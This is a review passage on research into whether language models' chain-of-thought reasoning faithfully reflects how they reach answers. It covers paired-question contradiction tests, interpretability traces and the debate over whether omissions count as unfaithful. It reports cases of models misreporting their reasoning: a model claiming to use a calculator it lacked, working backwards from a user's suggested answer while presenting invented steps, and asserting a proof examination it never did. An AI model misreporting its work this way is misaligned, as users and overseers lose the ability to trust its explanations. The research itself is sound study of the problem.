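Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for omissions in answers to plain factual questions, since ordinary questions don't come with hints. They asked models whether X is larger than Y and, separately, whether Y is larger than X, so answering yes to both or no to both is a contradiction. The 4,834 pairs covered subjects such as film release dates and the locations of places. Each model answered every question ten times, with step-by-step reasoning.

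One pair is about the Ajay River in India and Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned from the hemispheres and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 replies. The answer to the reversed question is yes, but Gemini answered no in 126 of 200 replies. In the example Arcuschin and colleagues print, it argued that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents.

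A pair counted as unfaithful if it met three conditions: accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model's answers to that type of question leaned towards yes or no overall, and the less accurate version was the one where that lean gave the wrong answer.

| Model | Type | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Instruction-tuned | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Instruction-tuned | 7.42% |
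| Llama 3.1 70B | Base | 3.25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | Instruction-tuned | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Reasoning | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 tokens of thinking | Reasoning | 0.04% |

The lowest figure is two unfaithful pairs out of 4,834, partly because that version of Claude sometimes declined to choose an answer. On 27% of the questions, it declined at least once in ten tries because it lacked information. With up to 64,000 tokens of thinking, that share fell to 6.5%. The model sometimes invented reasons for an answer instead, and its rate of unfaithful pairs rose slightly.

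Many of the cases could have an innocent explanation, since the order of the names may affect which facts a model recalls. In the median model, 52% of the unfaithful pairs involved only inconsistent facts, such as two release dates for the same film. In another 18%, the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed, which different recall can't explain. Arcuschin and colleagues could also partly detect the lean towards yes or no in a model's internal state before the reasoning began.

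They estimate that about 2% of their pairs are still ambiguous after several rounds of filtering. This matters little for GPT-4o mini but could explain some of the cases in models with rates of 2% or 3%.

### Tracing single answers inside a model

These tests mostly infer what a model computes from what it writes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. They built an approximate copy of the network from features, which are internal signals that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They traced how these features influenced one another on a given prompt, then suppressed some features in the real model to check whether its output changed as expected from the trace.

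When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, the trace of its internal computation matched the written steps and showed it computing the square root of 64. Claude could not calculate cos(23423) directly. In one reply, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have, and the trace showed no sign of a real calculation.

In another reply, Claude had to multiply the same cosine by 5, and the prompt said the user had got 4 by hand. The trace showed that Claude worked backwards from that answer, dividing 4 by 5 and writing 0.8 as if it had calculated the cosine. With the angle in radians, the true value is about 0.755, close enough to 0.8 that the invented step looks plausible.

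When Lindsey and colleagues changed the suggested answer to the cosine problem, Claude wrote different steps that led to the new answer. On the square root problem, a wrong suggestion did not affect the final answer. The cosine reply therefore resembles the invented apples case. It was unfaithful about how Claude arrived at 0.8, but Claude did multiply the written 0.8 by 5, so a test that altered this number might well change the answer.

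These cases show that such reasoning can occur, but not how often it does. The method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and they chose the published cases from those. The method also can't show why Claude used the suggested answer, or rule out a calculation that the approximate copy failed to capture.

### Easy questions and hard ones

One objection to the hint studies is that their questions were too easy. Anthropic acknowledges that its tasks did not require a chain of thought, and that a model might have to mention its true reasoning on harder ones. If a model can answer a question without writing out steps, its failure to mention a hint that changed its answer doesn't show how the steps work when the model needs them.

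The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024), develops this objection with two causal diagrams:

question → steps → answer

steps ← unwritten reasoning → answer

Tests of dependence check whether the model's answer depends on the written steps. On an easy question, the model may find the answer in a single pass, and both the steps and the stated answer may come from that pass. The steps could then accurately describe the model's computation even though changing them would not change the answer.

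An analogy in the post explains why inserted errors are hard to interpret. Suppose a machine takes control of a person's voice and makes them announce that everyone in France speaks Italian. It then releases them just before they name the main language of Paris. "Italian" would be consistent but false, and "French" would be true but would contradict the words the machine made them speak. A model that ignores an inserted error on an easy question is in the same position, and few people would want it to prefer consistency. (The writer has since withdrawn the post's description of Turpin and colleagues' experiment, but not its main argument.)

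The evidence on how much the model's answers depend on its written steps supports this reply. The steps mattered most on AQuA, where the model did worst without them, and they mattered more on harder sums. The theorems about transformers also imply that a model needs the steps to solve long enough serial problems.

The reply is weaker on whether the steps describe the model's computation. Anthropic found that its models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) similarly found that models usually gave the same answer with and without steps when they already leaned strongly towards one, but that unfaithful reasoning was more common when they had no strong leaning. Difficulty may therefore make a model rely on its steps without making the steps more complete.

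Researchers also disagree about whether an omission should count as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a short text can't list everything that influenced a computation spread across a whole network, so failing to mention a hint shows only that the account is incomplete. Many of the chains that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness, over half of them in some models. nostalgebraist notes that people's explanations of their own decisions leave things out too.

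That is a fair point about minor influences, but a hint that changed the answer is not minor. The title of Zaman and Srivastava's paper responds to *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), which found that about a quarter of the papers it surveyed treated chains of thought as a way to interpret models, and which recommends against doing so without further checks. The computing view requires only that the answer depend on the written steps, so omitted hints do little to weaken it. They matter much more to someone who reads the steps to find out why the model gave its answer.

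### What a model learns from tidy solutions

Document framing suggests a reason for the omissions. Human-written solutions usually leave out failed attempts and don't show whether the writer worked backwards from the answer. A model that has learned to continue such texts should write the same kind of argument, however it reached its answer. This is an inference from how base models learn, and none of these studies tested it.

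By the same argument, a chain of thought should omit influences that published solutions rarely mention. Writers almost never explain that they chose option A because the previous eight answers were A, so a model is unlikely to write this even when it is true of its own answer.

Other writers have proposed similar ideas. *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an article from the Canadian AI institute Amii, compares a model's reasoning to what a tutor might tell a student. A reader quoted in *AI CoT Reasoning Is Often Unfaithful* notes that people often make up explanations for their actions afterwards, and argues that a model has to learn both the words and the thought process they mask to predict such text well. If so, a base model might represent a writer's unstated motives without including them in the text it generates.

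Another of Arcuschin and colleagues' examples shows that a response can read like a proof while leaving out part of the argument. The problem, from the Putnam university competition, asks for which *n* the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive whole numbers. With thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a solution for *n* = 1 and tried one set of values for *n* = 2, which failed. It then wrote that careful examination had ruled out every *n* from 2 upwards. The answer was right, but the response contained no such examination. In a separate session, the same model checked the step and labelled it invalid.

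The inference concerns only what the written steps leave out. The model may still depend strongly on what they contain, since even tidy steps can hold results that later steps need.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models trained further after pretraining, although base models would be the best test. In Lanham and colleagues' dependence tests, the only base model was the one that wrote the mistakes inserted into the reasoning. They suggest that base models might depend more on their own text, since pretraining rewards a plausible continuation instead of an answer that people rate highly. If so, a base model would be more likely to follow an inserted error to a wrong answer.

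In Arcuschin and colleagues' table, the base Llama model had about 157 unfaithful pairs and its instruction-tuned counterpart had about 101. The base model had no training on human feedback, so such training can't be the only source of this kind of rationalisation. The result fits the inference from tidy write-ups, but it is weak evidence because it comes from a single pair of models from different releases, and a base model might also contradict itself more often for other reasons.

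Chen, Plaat and van Stein ran two small base models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, on GSM8K problems and copied internal features from a run with a chain-of-thought prompt into a run without one. This made the correct answer significantly more probable in the larger model but had no reliable effect in the smaller one. The prompt evidently changed the larger model's computation in a useful way, but the experiment does not show whether the model's written steps described that change. Base models of this size also solve few GSM8K problems.

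A more direct test would give one base model the same biased questions in two kinds of document, a textbook and a transcript of someone thinking aloud. If the omissions come from imitating polished explanations, the model should mention the bias more often in the transcript, even when the bias affects its answers equally in both.
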